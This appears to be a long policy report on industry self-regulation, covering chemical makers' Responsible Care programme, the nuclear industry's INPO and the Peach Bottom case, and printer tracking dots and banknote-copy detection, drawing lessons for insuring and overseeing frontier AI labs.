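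## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

DNA suppliers worry that one company's mistake could ruin the reputation of all of them, and American chemical companies experienced something close to that in the 1980s. In December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation.

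Chemical companies also sell mostly to other manufacturers. Nash writes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that people knew about the dangers of chemicals but rarely noticed the benefits, whereas they could feel the benefits of a medicine. Drug makers had no plans for a similar code.

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association in the United States, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 member companies produced most of the industry's output. The association later changed its name to the American Chemistry Council.

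### What members had to do

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered pollution, accidents in the plant, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products, and relations with people living nearby.

The codes required companies to work on particular areas but set no targets for them. Under the pollution code, for example, a company had to keep reducing its waste and releases, but it could choose by how much. King and Lenox note that it could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

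Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. At first, companies had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only a consultant, who added up the results for the whole membership, saw individual companies' results.

### Why nobody checked

The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it expelled nobody in the first decade. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may impose on each other. The association also depended on its members' fees, and a company that disliked being inspected could leave and still benefit from the association's lobbying.

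The association relied on embarrassment instead. It held thousands of meetings a year where members could compare their experiences, and executives whose companies lagged had to face their peers. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and asked for the names of the slowest companies so that board members and staff could press them. Nash writes that some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure. The association therefore had some power over laggards, but using it risked driving them out.

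### What King and Lenox measured

Since 1987, US factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. King and Lenox used these reports to compare members of the voluntary programme with non-members, a comparison that is impossible in most industries. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were by 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants.

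King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of one can do far more harm than a pound of another. They set the weights in inverse proportion to the size of spill that a company must report to the government, which is one pound for the most toxic substances, such as arsenic, and 5,000 pounds for fairly harmless ones, such as isopropyl alcohol.

Large plants also release more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each branch of the industry and each year, King and Lenox estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release. They scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that level, then averaged the scores of each company's plants.

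Large companies, well-known companies and companies that made little besides chemicals were more likely to be members. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, much like the large firms in Olson's theory that pay for a shared benefit on their own. But members also tended to be in dirtier branches of the industry, and to release more pollution than other companies in the same branch.

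Between 1990 and 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'. The difference was small, about a ninth of the usual variation in a company's improvement from year to year. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, perhaps because few companies did either. They concluded that the programme probably hadn't made members improve faster, and were more cautious about whether it had slowed them down.

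The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members sped up their yearly reductions by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. That is possible, but any other change around 1990 that affected non-members more would have produced the same pattern.

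There are other reasons to treat the result cautiously. Members may have reported their releases more honestly than non-members, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The statistical model also explains less than a tenth of the differences in companies' improvement, partly because pollution tends to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment and then stay level for years. The codes also covered more than toxic releases.

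### Who joins, and what they do once inside

Two problems from insurance economics could explain why members did no better. The first is adverse selection. People who expect to fall ill are more eager to buy health insurance, and a company that pollutes heavily has more to gain from being seen as responsible. After an accident or in a lawsuit, it can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. The second is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once insured. A member may feel less pressure to clean up, and if nobody inspects it, it can cut its efforts without losing its membership.

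The remedy depends on which problem an association has. It can reduce adverse selection by screening applicants, but it has to keep checking its members to prevent moral hazard.

The dirtier membership in 1990 is weak evidence of adverse selection, because most of those companies had joined the association before Responsible Care existed. They could, however, have left when the codes became compulsory. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were also dirtier than companies that stayed out, but so were the companies that left, and King and Lenox saw no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or clean ones to leave.

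Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the two effects. They needed a factor that made a company more likely to be a member but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. For companies with several plants, they used conditions at the other plants. If local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up in New Jersey, for instance, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the rules give it no new reason to pollute less at its Louisiana plant. They also used whether a company had belonged to the association before the programme began.

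In a simple comparison covering 1990 to 2001, members' plants released about 20 percent more toxic pollution per employee than similar plants outside the programme. Most of that gap came from the kind of company that joined. After correcting for this, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 percent, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates were consistent with the programme having any effect from a 2 percent cut in pollution to a 12 percent increase.

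That was a working paper. The two economists published their final results in 2013, using data from 3,278 plants, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. This would mean that moral hazard was substantial too. But the size of the effect depends on the sample and the method, and the method works only if companies don't transfer cleaner technology between their plants. None of the studies found that membership reduced pollution on average.

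### Fewer accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a very different result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted accidents at work that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and estimated that membership prevented about 3 a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. When they matched each member's plant with a similar one outside the programme, the estimate was 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both methods point to fewer accidents.

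Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously because they had more to gain from them. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its own workers and is on the news that evening. Routine pollution mostly harms other people, and King and Lenox needed ten years of data to see that members were behind. If so, members followed the parts of the programme that served their own interests and neglected the parts that mainly helped others.

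Interviews at 16 mid-sized members in the 1990s partly fit this account. Nash reports that some companies said the programme had changed how they thought about safety and the environment, while others had done little more than document their existing practices. But all 16 had begun to audit the companies that transported their chemicals, and nearly all had involved more employees in dealing with their neighbors.

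### When outside auditors arrived

In the mid-1990s, members could ask for an outside review of their programme. The association hired a consultant, who put together a team of chemical industry managers and community members. The team checked whether the company had, for example, a plan for a chemical spill on the road, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. By July 2000, about half of the members had gone through a review.

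The association then required every member to pass an audit by an independent firm. It announced the change in 2002, launched the new system in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to comply (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Auditors visit headquarters and some plants, and members must renew their certificates every three years.

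Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, credits it with helping to bring about the reform. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that the industry resisted at first but then responded constructively, and that later research suggested the changes were working. That research appeared in 2005, the year the certification system began, so it can't show the effect of compulsory certification.

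Later studies were able to test the effect of certification, and they found no clear one. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, who published their final results in 2019, compared members' plants with others before and after the change. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they could not detect any effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect.

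This is consistent with the earlier finding that members had fewer accidents. That finding compares members with non-members up to 2001, while Li and colleagues examine whether members improved further after the audits began. If members had already made the safety improvements that were in their interest, the audits may have led to few others.

The audits also checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and tracking progress, not whether it released less pollution. This can't be the whole explanation, because ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also certifies systems, and the two studies of it that Vidovic and colleagues consider most careful found lower emissions at certified plants. However, companies choose to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas Responsible Care imposed certification on every member, including those that had joined when nobody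 checked.

Government rules had also expanded by then. They covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. Companies outside the programme therefore had to do most of the same things, which left less for certification to change.

### An association that did expel members

Chemical distributors, which buy from the manufacturers and deliver to smaller customers, adopted their own code in 1991. Their association suspended several companies for missing the first self-assessment deadline, and all of them later complied and rejoined. It expelled three in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. After it made on-site audits compulsory in 1998, it expelled nine more.

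The distributors could do this because their suppliers supported the code. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check on the companies that handled their products. Distributors were tired of a separate inspection from each supplier, so a common audit saved them trouble, and a distributor that failed to satisfy its suppliers risked losing them. Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. AstraZeneca did this with its DNA suppliers.

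A comparison of four trade programmes in the chemical, textile and paper industries suggests that expulsion also affects who joins. Lenox and Nash studied more than 4,000 companies and found that at least one programme tended to attract dirtier companies, while another tended to attract cleaner ones. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) writes that the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a record of expelling members, and the less successful ones did not. Because there were only four programmes, which differed in many other ways, expulsion is only a plausible explanation. The comparison also doesn't show that expulsions reduced pollution, since a programme can attract clean companies without making any company cleaner.

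### Why the members stayed

Responsible Care grew while its members were improving no faster than anyone else. A company that looked only at the number of signatories would have thought the programme was doing well. Members had little reason to leave and free ride from outside, because they could keep the label while doing very little in return. A standard that requires so little can keep its members without protecting anyone.

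It is harder to explain why some members did make an effort. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data from the chemical industry to test whether companies took part for a benefit that only members received or to sustain a programme that helped the whole industry. The data fitted the second explanation better. Lenox's earlier paper names Dow and DuPont as the sort of company that would do this, and suggests that the programme would probably collapse if they left. It could survive without the small firms that never joined.

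When one chemical company had an accident, investors also sold shares in others with similar operations. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that these losses became much smaller after Responsible Care began, according to the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. King calls the programme a financial success but worries that such programmes gain "undue credence" with regulators and the public, since members hadn't cut pollution any faster.

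Investors may have had better grounds than that suggests, because they were reacting to accidents, and members seem to have had fewer of them. Membership was not a sign of cleaner air, however.

### Keeping the law away

Companies may also regulate themselves to forestall a law. In the economic theory of such self-regulation, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organize and campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, the two sides fight over how strict the law will be.

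Suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to citizens, and a campaign to get it would cost them $30 million. If companies voluntarily provide $75 million of the benefit, a law would add only $25 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The companies avoid the strict law, and the citizens are better off too, with $75 million instead of the $70 million they would have had after paying for a campaign. If a campaign cost only $10 million, the companies would have to provide at least $90 million to prevent it. We should therefore expect companies to clean up more where their critics are better organized.

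Data from US states fit this prediction, since companies reduced toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members. The threat of a law may explain this, but members may also sue, protest or boycott, and these pressures are hard to separate using state data of this kind.

This kind of bargain works only if citizens can see what they are getting. Suppose the companies provide $20 million of benefit but citizens believe it is $75 million. The citizens won't campaign, and they end up $50 million worse off than if they had. An ineffective programme with a good reputation can be worse than none, because it removes the pressure for something better.

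Responsible Care doesn't seem to have delayed regulation for long, since the government had made much of the programme compulsory by 2002. But the laws might have come sooner or been stricter without it. For the companies that new rules would hurt most, even a delay may have been worth the cost. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a model by Dawson and Segerson in which enough of these companies cut pollution to keep a programme credible, even while others free ride. But when they looked for such companies in their own data, they found that the programme had clearly reduced pollution at only about 1 percent of members' plants.

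King and Lenox concluded that a programme like this needs penalties, and that informed outsiders should help impose them. They contrasted it with the nuclear power industry, where a government regulator backed the companies' inspections of each other. The later findings on certification suggest that outsiders are not enough if they check paperwork instead of results. The programme continues. The American Chemistry Council's *Chemical Safety* describes how, after a series of serious accidents at plants along the Houston Ship Channel in Texas, members brought together safety specialists to work out what had gone wrong.

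### The five questions

1. **How many firms matter?** About 1,500 companies made chemicals in the United States, and fewer than 200 of them set the standard. Any one of the 1,500 could damage the industry's reputation with a bad accident.
2. **Can defection be seen?** Anyone could see who had joined. Public data on toxic releases eventually let researchers see how members as a group were doing, but until 2005 no independent auditor had to check whether a company followed the codes.
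3. **What does compliance cost?** Complying on paper cost little, because companies chose their own targets. Real cuts in pollution could require new equipment or a different production process.
4. **How much harm can one defector do?** Pollution adds up across plants, so a company that ignores the code does roughly its own share of the harm. A single accident can kill thousands of people and hurt every company in the industry.
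5. **What sanction or backstop exists?** The association threatened expulsion but did not use it in the programme's first decade, and relied on pressure from other members. Compulsory audits came later, with no measurable effect on pollution or accidents. The stronger backstop was the law, which by 2002 covered three quarters of what the programme had originally asked for and applied to companies that had never joined.

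## Nuclear power companies after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear power industry, which King and Lenox contrasted with Responsible Care, also began to police itself after an accident. In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to meeting government requirements. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit organisation whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. Francisco Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it.

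### Why each company cared about the others

*Hostages of Each Other*, by Rees, is the best-known history of INPO. Industry officials told Rees that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards they believed that another accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every plant in the country.

Later events bore them out. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, and the accident strengthened campaigns against nuclear power as far away as Germany and Switzerland, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

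By 2010, 26 American utilities ran 104 reactors, an average of four each. If every reactor is equally likely to have an accident, an average utility faces a 96 percent chance that the next one will happen at another company's plant. Running its own reactors well does almost nothing to reduce that risk, so it has good reason to pay for inspections of everyone else's. It is also somewhat tempted to free ride, because it would bear only part of the damage that its own accident did to the industry.

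### Inspections, grades, insurance and the regulator

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill. It found that INPO inspected each plant every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for at least 18 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection.

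INPO's team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site, and another week or two on its report. It watched people work and put operators through simulated emergencies. INPO discouraged box-ticking. It also paid industry salaries, so its inspectors knew as much as the people they inspected. Ho Nieh, chair of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

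INPO gives each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and shows them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why at the meeting. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. In 2010 about 40 percent of plants had a 1, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4.

The public never sees the grades. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more willing to admit problems, but it also keeps customers and neighbors from putting pressure on a badly run plant. The pressure has to come from the other chief executives, the insurer and the NRC instead.

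The insurer is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual controlled by the utilities it insures. It covers damage to the plant, decontamination, and losses when the plant can't produce power. A utility that wants NEIL's insurance must belong to INPO or prove that it has equally good oversight. When the oil spill commission reported, no utility had ever tried to prove this. NEIL can also look at the grades, and it charges better plants less. A utility that neglects safety therefore pays higher premiums, and the others lose nothing by punishing it.

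Insurance hadn't prevented the Three Mile Island accident. A different insurer, owned by shareholders, already covered the utilities' liability for harm to other people. A 1975 law also required all the utilities to share the cost of a very large accident, payable only after it happened. Trout takes this as a sign that mutual insurers are better at making companies police each other. One accident is weak evidence for that, but it suggests that the prospect of sharing a cost in the distant future wasn't enough to make the utilities work together.

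The NRC licenses every reactor and can order a plant to shut down. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

### A member that ignored the warnings

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, fell far short of INPO's standards for years while remaining a member in good standing. The fullest record is a letter to the company's board from INPO's president, Zack Pate. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

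In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that the plant was getting worse and told the chief executive and the president. A year later INPO gave it a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again after the company's managers reacted defensively. In April 1986 he met the two executives privately, after operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Inspectors returned that October, found some improvement and improved its grade to 4.

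The NRC was also complaining. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, which it blamed on inattention and complacency. In November the NRC's chairman met the chief executive to express his concern.

Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room staff more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers complained to managers without success, then told the NRC. According to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the NRC heard on 24 March 1987 that operators were sleeping on duty. A week later it gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running. The other was already closed for refuelling. The company's internal investigators also heard about video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

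The shutdown did not immediately change how the company was run. In the recovery plan they submitted in August, its managers mostly blamed the operators. INPO told a committee of the board that any improvements were unlikely to last, and in September the NRC's commissioners rejected the company's claim that the trouble was confined to the plant. The same month INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. The company then announced a reorganisation that left mostly the same people in charge. When INPO's inspectors presented their latest findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were still telling him about problems when he had just reorganised.

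Pate wrote to the board on 11 January 1988. He called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and blamed the people at the top. He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, but apparently nobody at headquarters had been held to account. He wanted copies sent to every director, NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January with a note saying that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later. The chief executive, James Everett, left in April, according to a chronology that Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, compiled largely from press reports. The first reactor did not restart until the spring of 1989.

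### Whether peer pressure or the regulator did the work

The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant. Pate contradicts this in his letter, where he credits the General Electric engineers with alerting the NRC. INPO had found bad management early, but contractors who worked alongside the operators on every shift were the ones who reported the sleeping.

By the time Peach Bottom was shut down, INPO's private warnings had failed for 27 months. As of 2010, an INPO grade of 5 was supposed to trigger a shutdown, but in the 1980s Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after first receiving that grade. The NRC's warnings had failed too, and its $200,000 fine in 1986 was trivial. During the shutdown, the company spent about $5 million a month on replacement electricity, so the fine would have covered little more than a day of it.

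Closing the plant made resistance expensive. Pennsylvania's utility regulator cut the company's rates by $37 million a year, and the plant's other owners sued. Estimates of the total cost range from $250 million to $300 million. The NRC later added a $1.25 million fine, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) called the largest in the agency's history.

The shutdown gave the board a reason to act, and INPO told the board that the company's top managers were the problem. The NRC might have forced them out without INPO's help, because it had already rejected the company's explanation and controlled the restart. The NRC wrote that the company produced a comprehensive plan only after "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations". INPO probably sped up the change and extended it to more senior managers. But if the plant had still been running and earning money, Pate's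 letter would probably have had little more effect than the earlier letters.

### Whether the plants became safer

Nuclear plants have a much better safety record than they did in the 1980s. The oil spill commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and about a sixth the rate of radiation accidents. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) describes further gains over the past decade, in a chapter INPO wrote about the industry's own efforts.

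It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO, because every nuclear utility joined and there are no outsiders to compare its members with, as there were for Responsible Care. Government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and concluded that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power, but such a model depends on assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

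Changes in ownership may explain some of the later improvement. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared sold reactors with the rest and found that safety improved after the sales. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, links deregulation and mergers to a 10 percentage point rise in operating efficiency, mostly because plants were out of service for fewer days. But *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a later paper that corrected problems in the emergency shutdown data, found a much smaller effect on safety, with no statistically significant effect before 2008.

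The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an organisation can impartially judge the companies that fund it. The group's *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* describes allegations the NRC received in 2007 that security guards were routinely sleeping at the Peach Bottom plant and that managers knew.

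### What made it easier for utilities

In INPO's early years, utilities sold power at prices set by regulators and rarely competed for customers. A utility could lend its best engineers to a neighbor without losing business, and could usually recover the cost from its customers.

Cost recovery also let utilities pass on some of the cost of running a plant badly. In a 2014 summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman suggests that this weakened their incentive to avoid long shutdowns. The independent producers that bought reactors had to bear such losses themselves. INPO kept all its members when competition arrived, so it evidently didn't need regulated prices to survive, though those prices may have helped it get started.

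Safety also partly paid for itself. INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million came to a little under $1 million per reactor. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. On those rough figures, the fee is worth paying if it prevents one such shutdown per reactor every ten years. A well-run plant spends more time producing electricity, whereas an AI lab that tests its models for longer releases them later.

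A utility also could not escape by moving, because a reactor stays where it is and its owner needs a federal license to run it. The oil spill commission added that nuclear plants used a small number of well-known designs, which made it easier to compare plants and share good practice.

Some of these advantages may be disappearing. Dozens of companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, now want to build new kinds of reactor. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo, another of the nine, hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to a system designed for larger reactors. The companies may eventually face pressure to join from insurers, which use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a plant and how much to charge.

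The NRC plans fewer inspections, which Nieh has justified by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But if INPO's influence depends on the threat of a strict regulator, as Peach Bottom suggests, fewer inspections could weaken that culture.

### Proposals for an INPO for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes adapting this system to frontier labs. Developers would be liable for AI catastrophes up to a fixed limit, whether or not they were careless, and the law would require them to insure against that liability. The labs that succeed fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay something for the risk every year, before any disaster.

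In the 2025 article, Trout recommends steering the major labs into a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. The labs could vote on each other's conduct through its board and jointly pay for inspections and safety research. Government approval would protect them from antitrust claims over safety rules. A lab could not use an insurer it owned alone, since it would then be inspecting itself. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

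Trout doubts that the labs will build a body like INPO on their own, and thinks their existing association, the Frontier Model Forum, has a "very long way to go" before it resembles one. Competitors distrust each other, worry about antitrust law, and are tempted to free ride. The utilities overcame some of the same obstacles only after Three Mile Island.

Insurers would struggle to price the risk because there are few past losses to learn from. Trout concedes that insurers handle dangers they can identify much better than ones nobody has thought of, but doubts that any other institution does better. Commercial insurance also runs out at around $20 billion, so the government or the victims would bear any losses beyond that. And insurers sometimes reduce their payouts by helping clients avoid lawsuits instead of accidents, though Trout thinks clear and strict liability would make this harder.

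Peer inspection would be harder to copy. Oil companies worried that inspectors from rival firms would learn their secrets, and AI labs have at least as much reason to worry. An engineer on loan from another lab might learn how a new model works or how soon it will be ready. Permanent inspectors who never return to a competitor would reduce the problem, but they would lack some of the current expertise that INPO gets from its borrowed inspectors.

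An insurance mandate would also be a law, so it could solve the problem of the outsider only where it applies. A nuclear utility can't supply Pennsylvania from a reactor on another continent, but a foreign lab can offer its model over the internet or publish it for anyone to download. Unless governments could block their residents' access to such models, anyone who wanted to misuse the models could still get them.

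*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, found that researchers who study domestic safety rules are quite optimistic about borrowing from nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The Peach Bottom case supports that optimism only if governments also give an AI regulator powers like the NRC's. Without a regulator that can halt a lab's work, an INPO for AI would have to rely on private warnings like those Philadelphia Electric ignored for more than two years.

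### The five questions

1. **How many firms matter?** Every company that runs a reactor matters. There were 26 in 2010, all of them members of INPO. The new reactor companies will add to the number, and many haven't joined.
2. **Can defection be seen?** INPO's inspectors can see most of it, and they share the grades with the other chief executives and the insurer but not with the public. They can still miss what happens between visits, as they did at Peach Bottom.
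3. **What does compliance cost?** INPO's fees came to about $1 million per reactor in 2010. Utilities also lend staff and pay for repairs, but they get some of the money back through fewer shutdowns.
4. **How much harm can one defector do?** One badly run plant can endanger the people around it and turn the public against every other plant. Good management elsewhere does not prevent either.
5. **What sanction or backstop exists?** A careless utility faces embarrassment in front of its peers, higher premiums and possibly the loss of its insurance. Behind these is the NRC's power to close the plant, which it had to use before Philadelphia Electric changed its management.

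## Printers that mark pages and refuse to copy banknotes

INPO has to send inspectors into a nuclear plant to find out whether it is well run, but printer and copier makers have adopted two safeguards that need no on-site inspectors because they are built into the product. Many color laser printers leave tiny yellow dots on each page that identify the machine. Many copiers and image editors recognise banknotes and block attempts to copy them. Governments wanted both safeguards to stop counterfeiting, and mostly got them without passing a law.

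### A serial number in yellow dots

As with a watermark on AI output, a detector can read the dots, but a person usually doesn't notice them. They cover less than a thousandth of the page, according to Xerox researcher Peter Crean, interviewed in *Government Uses Color Laser Printer Technology to Track Documents* (Tuohey, 2004). Anyone can find them with a magnifying glass and a blue light, which makes the yellow dots look black.

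In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, decoded the tracking dots that Xerox's DocuColor printers put on pages. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains that the printers repeat a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows all over the page. The top row and the leftmost column serve only to catch reading errors. In the other seven rows, a dot stands for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1, from top to bottom, and the dots in a column add up to a number. A printer with the serial number 654321 records it in three columns, as 65 (dots at 64 and 1), 43 (dots at 32, 8, 2 and 1) and 21 (dots at 16, 4 and 1). Other columns give the date and time of printing.

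The police need the manufacturer's help to trace a serial number to a person. The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, reads the brand and serial number from a suspect note and contacts the company. Some companies, including Xerox, look up the buyer in a customer database.

The system was international from early on. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history built on government documents, describes software called BITMAP that the Japanese manufacturers' association supplied to police forces. An officer scanned a forged note, BITMAP identified the manufacturer, and the manufacturer identified the machine free of charge. By 1998, it reports, some 23 countries were receiving the software on floppy disks.

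### A watermark in the banknote

Central banks supplied the second safeguard. In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks, which represent eleven large economies, authorised a system to stop people from copying notes with personal computers. The Bank for International Settlements announced in *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) that the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) had built the system and that several leading manufacturers had adopted it. The group had 27 members then and now lists 36 on its website.

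The system centres on a digital watermark from the American company Digimarc that goes into the note's artwork, according to Currency News. Software that finds the watermark in an image blocks the copy. Digimarc explained that a detector could act when someone scans a note, opens the image file or prints it, according to meeting minutes circulated by the Bank for International Settlements (1998). The central banks also owned a set of "common marks" for banknotes, and any company could develop a product to recognise them.

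The trade publication GCN (2004) reported that the central banks gave the detection code to companies free of charge. Adobe built it into Photoshop CS, released in October 2003, and the banks asked Adobe not to publicise this. An Adobe spokesman said other image editors and many color copiers already used the technology. The US Federal Reserve would not say how many companies had adopted it, citing confidentiality agreements, so the code's coverage is much harder to judge than that of the yellow dots.

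### Why the manufacturers agreed

Crean gave Tuohey the most direct account of how the dots began. He said Xerox developed the first version itself, about 20 years before the interview, because "several countries had expressed concern about allowing us to sell the printers". Other companies followed. If he is right, Xerox adopted the safeguard to keep its access to foreign markets.

Pressure from the US government is less well documented. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reported that the Secret Service had admitted to a deal with selected manufacturers. Anzuoni's *Tracing Paper* cites unnamed industry insiders who said American officials had made clear that printers without traceable marks could be difficult to sell. Anzuoni also writes that Japan was the first government to require the codes, but doesn't identify a law. As of 2014, no law required manufacturers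 to track users in this way or prevented them from stopping, according to the abstract of a research paper that the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*.

Documents from the 1990s show that the manufacturers' association proposed the arrangement and called it voluntary. According to the 1998 minutes, the association had paid the whole cost of the tracing system until then and was asking the central banks for 500,000 yen towards an upgrade. The minutes also include a reminder for delegates to report any trouble getting information from individual copier makers. Some companies were evidently slower to help than others, and the central banks were keeping track of them.

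*Tracking dots in printers* argues that manufacturers feared governments would otherwise shut down their industry or regulate it into insignificance. This fits Crean's account, but it is largely the writer's interpretation of the manufacturers' motives.

The official explanation for banknote detection is that companies recognised the harm that forged money does to their customers and the public. But CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* also mentions that a number of countries were considering legislation, procurement preferences and import restrictions. The prospect of such measures would give a company a good reason to cooperate early, though we can only infer whether any company adopted the system because of it.

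### How many printers leave dots

EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* draws on test pages from supporters in about a dozen countries, as well as press reports and manufacturers' statements. Of the 199 models it covers, 136 (68 percent) left dots, 53 left none that EFF could see, and 10 were unclear.

The 53 models without visible dots include all 14 Oki models and all 4 Samsung models. Nearly all the rest came from Hewlett-Packard and Xerox, which marked many of their other models. The list therefore doesn't divide neatly into companies that took part and companies that stayed out.

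A printer that leaves no yellow dots may still encode its serial number on the page in some other way. EFF warned in 2017 that all recent color laser printers probably print some kind of tracking code, including those it had listed as free of dots. It based this partly on government documents suggesting a secret agreement with all the major manufacturers, though it could not confirm that the agreement existed.

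Dave_Minsky's forum post, *FOIA Request Shows Which Printer Companies Cooperated With US Government*, draws on a Secret Service reply to a records request. The post doesn't name Oki or Samsung, which would fit EFF's results. But it doesn't name Epson either, and all six Epson models on EFF's list left dots, so the post is poor evidence about which companies stayed out.

The largest published analysis is *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents*, by Richter, Escher and colleagues (2018) at the Technical University of Dresden. They examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and found four patterns, one of them previously unknown, with grids of 48, 64, 69 or 98 points. Moody reports in *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots* that the researchers could read the manufacturer and serial number in every pattern, and the date and time for some printers.

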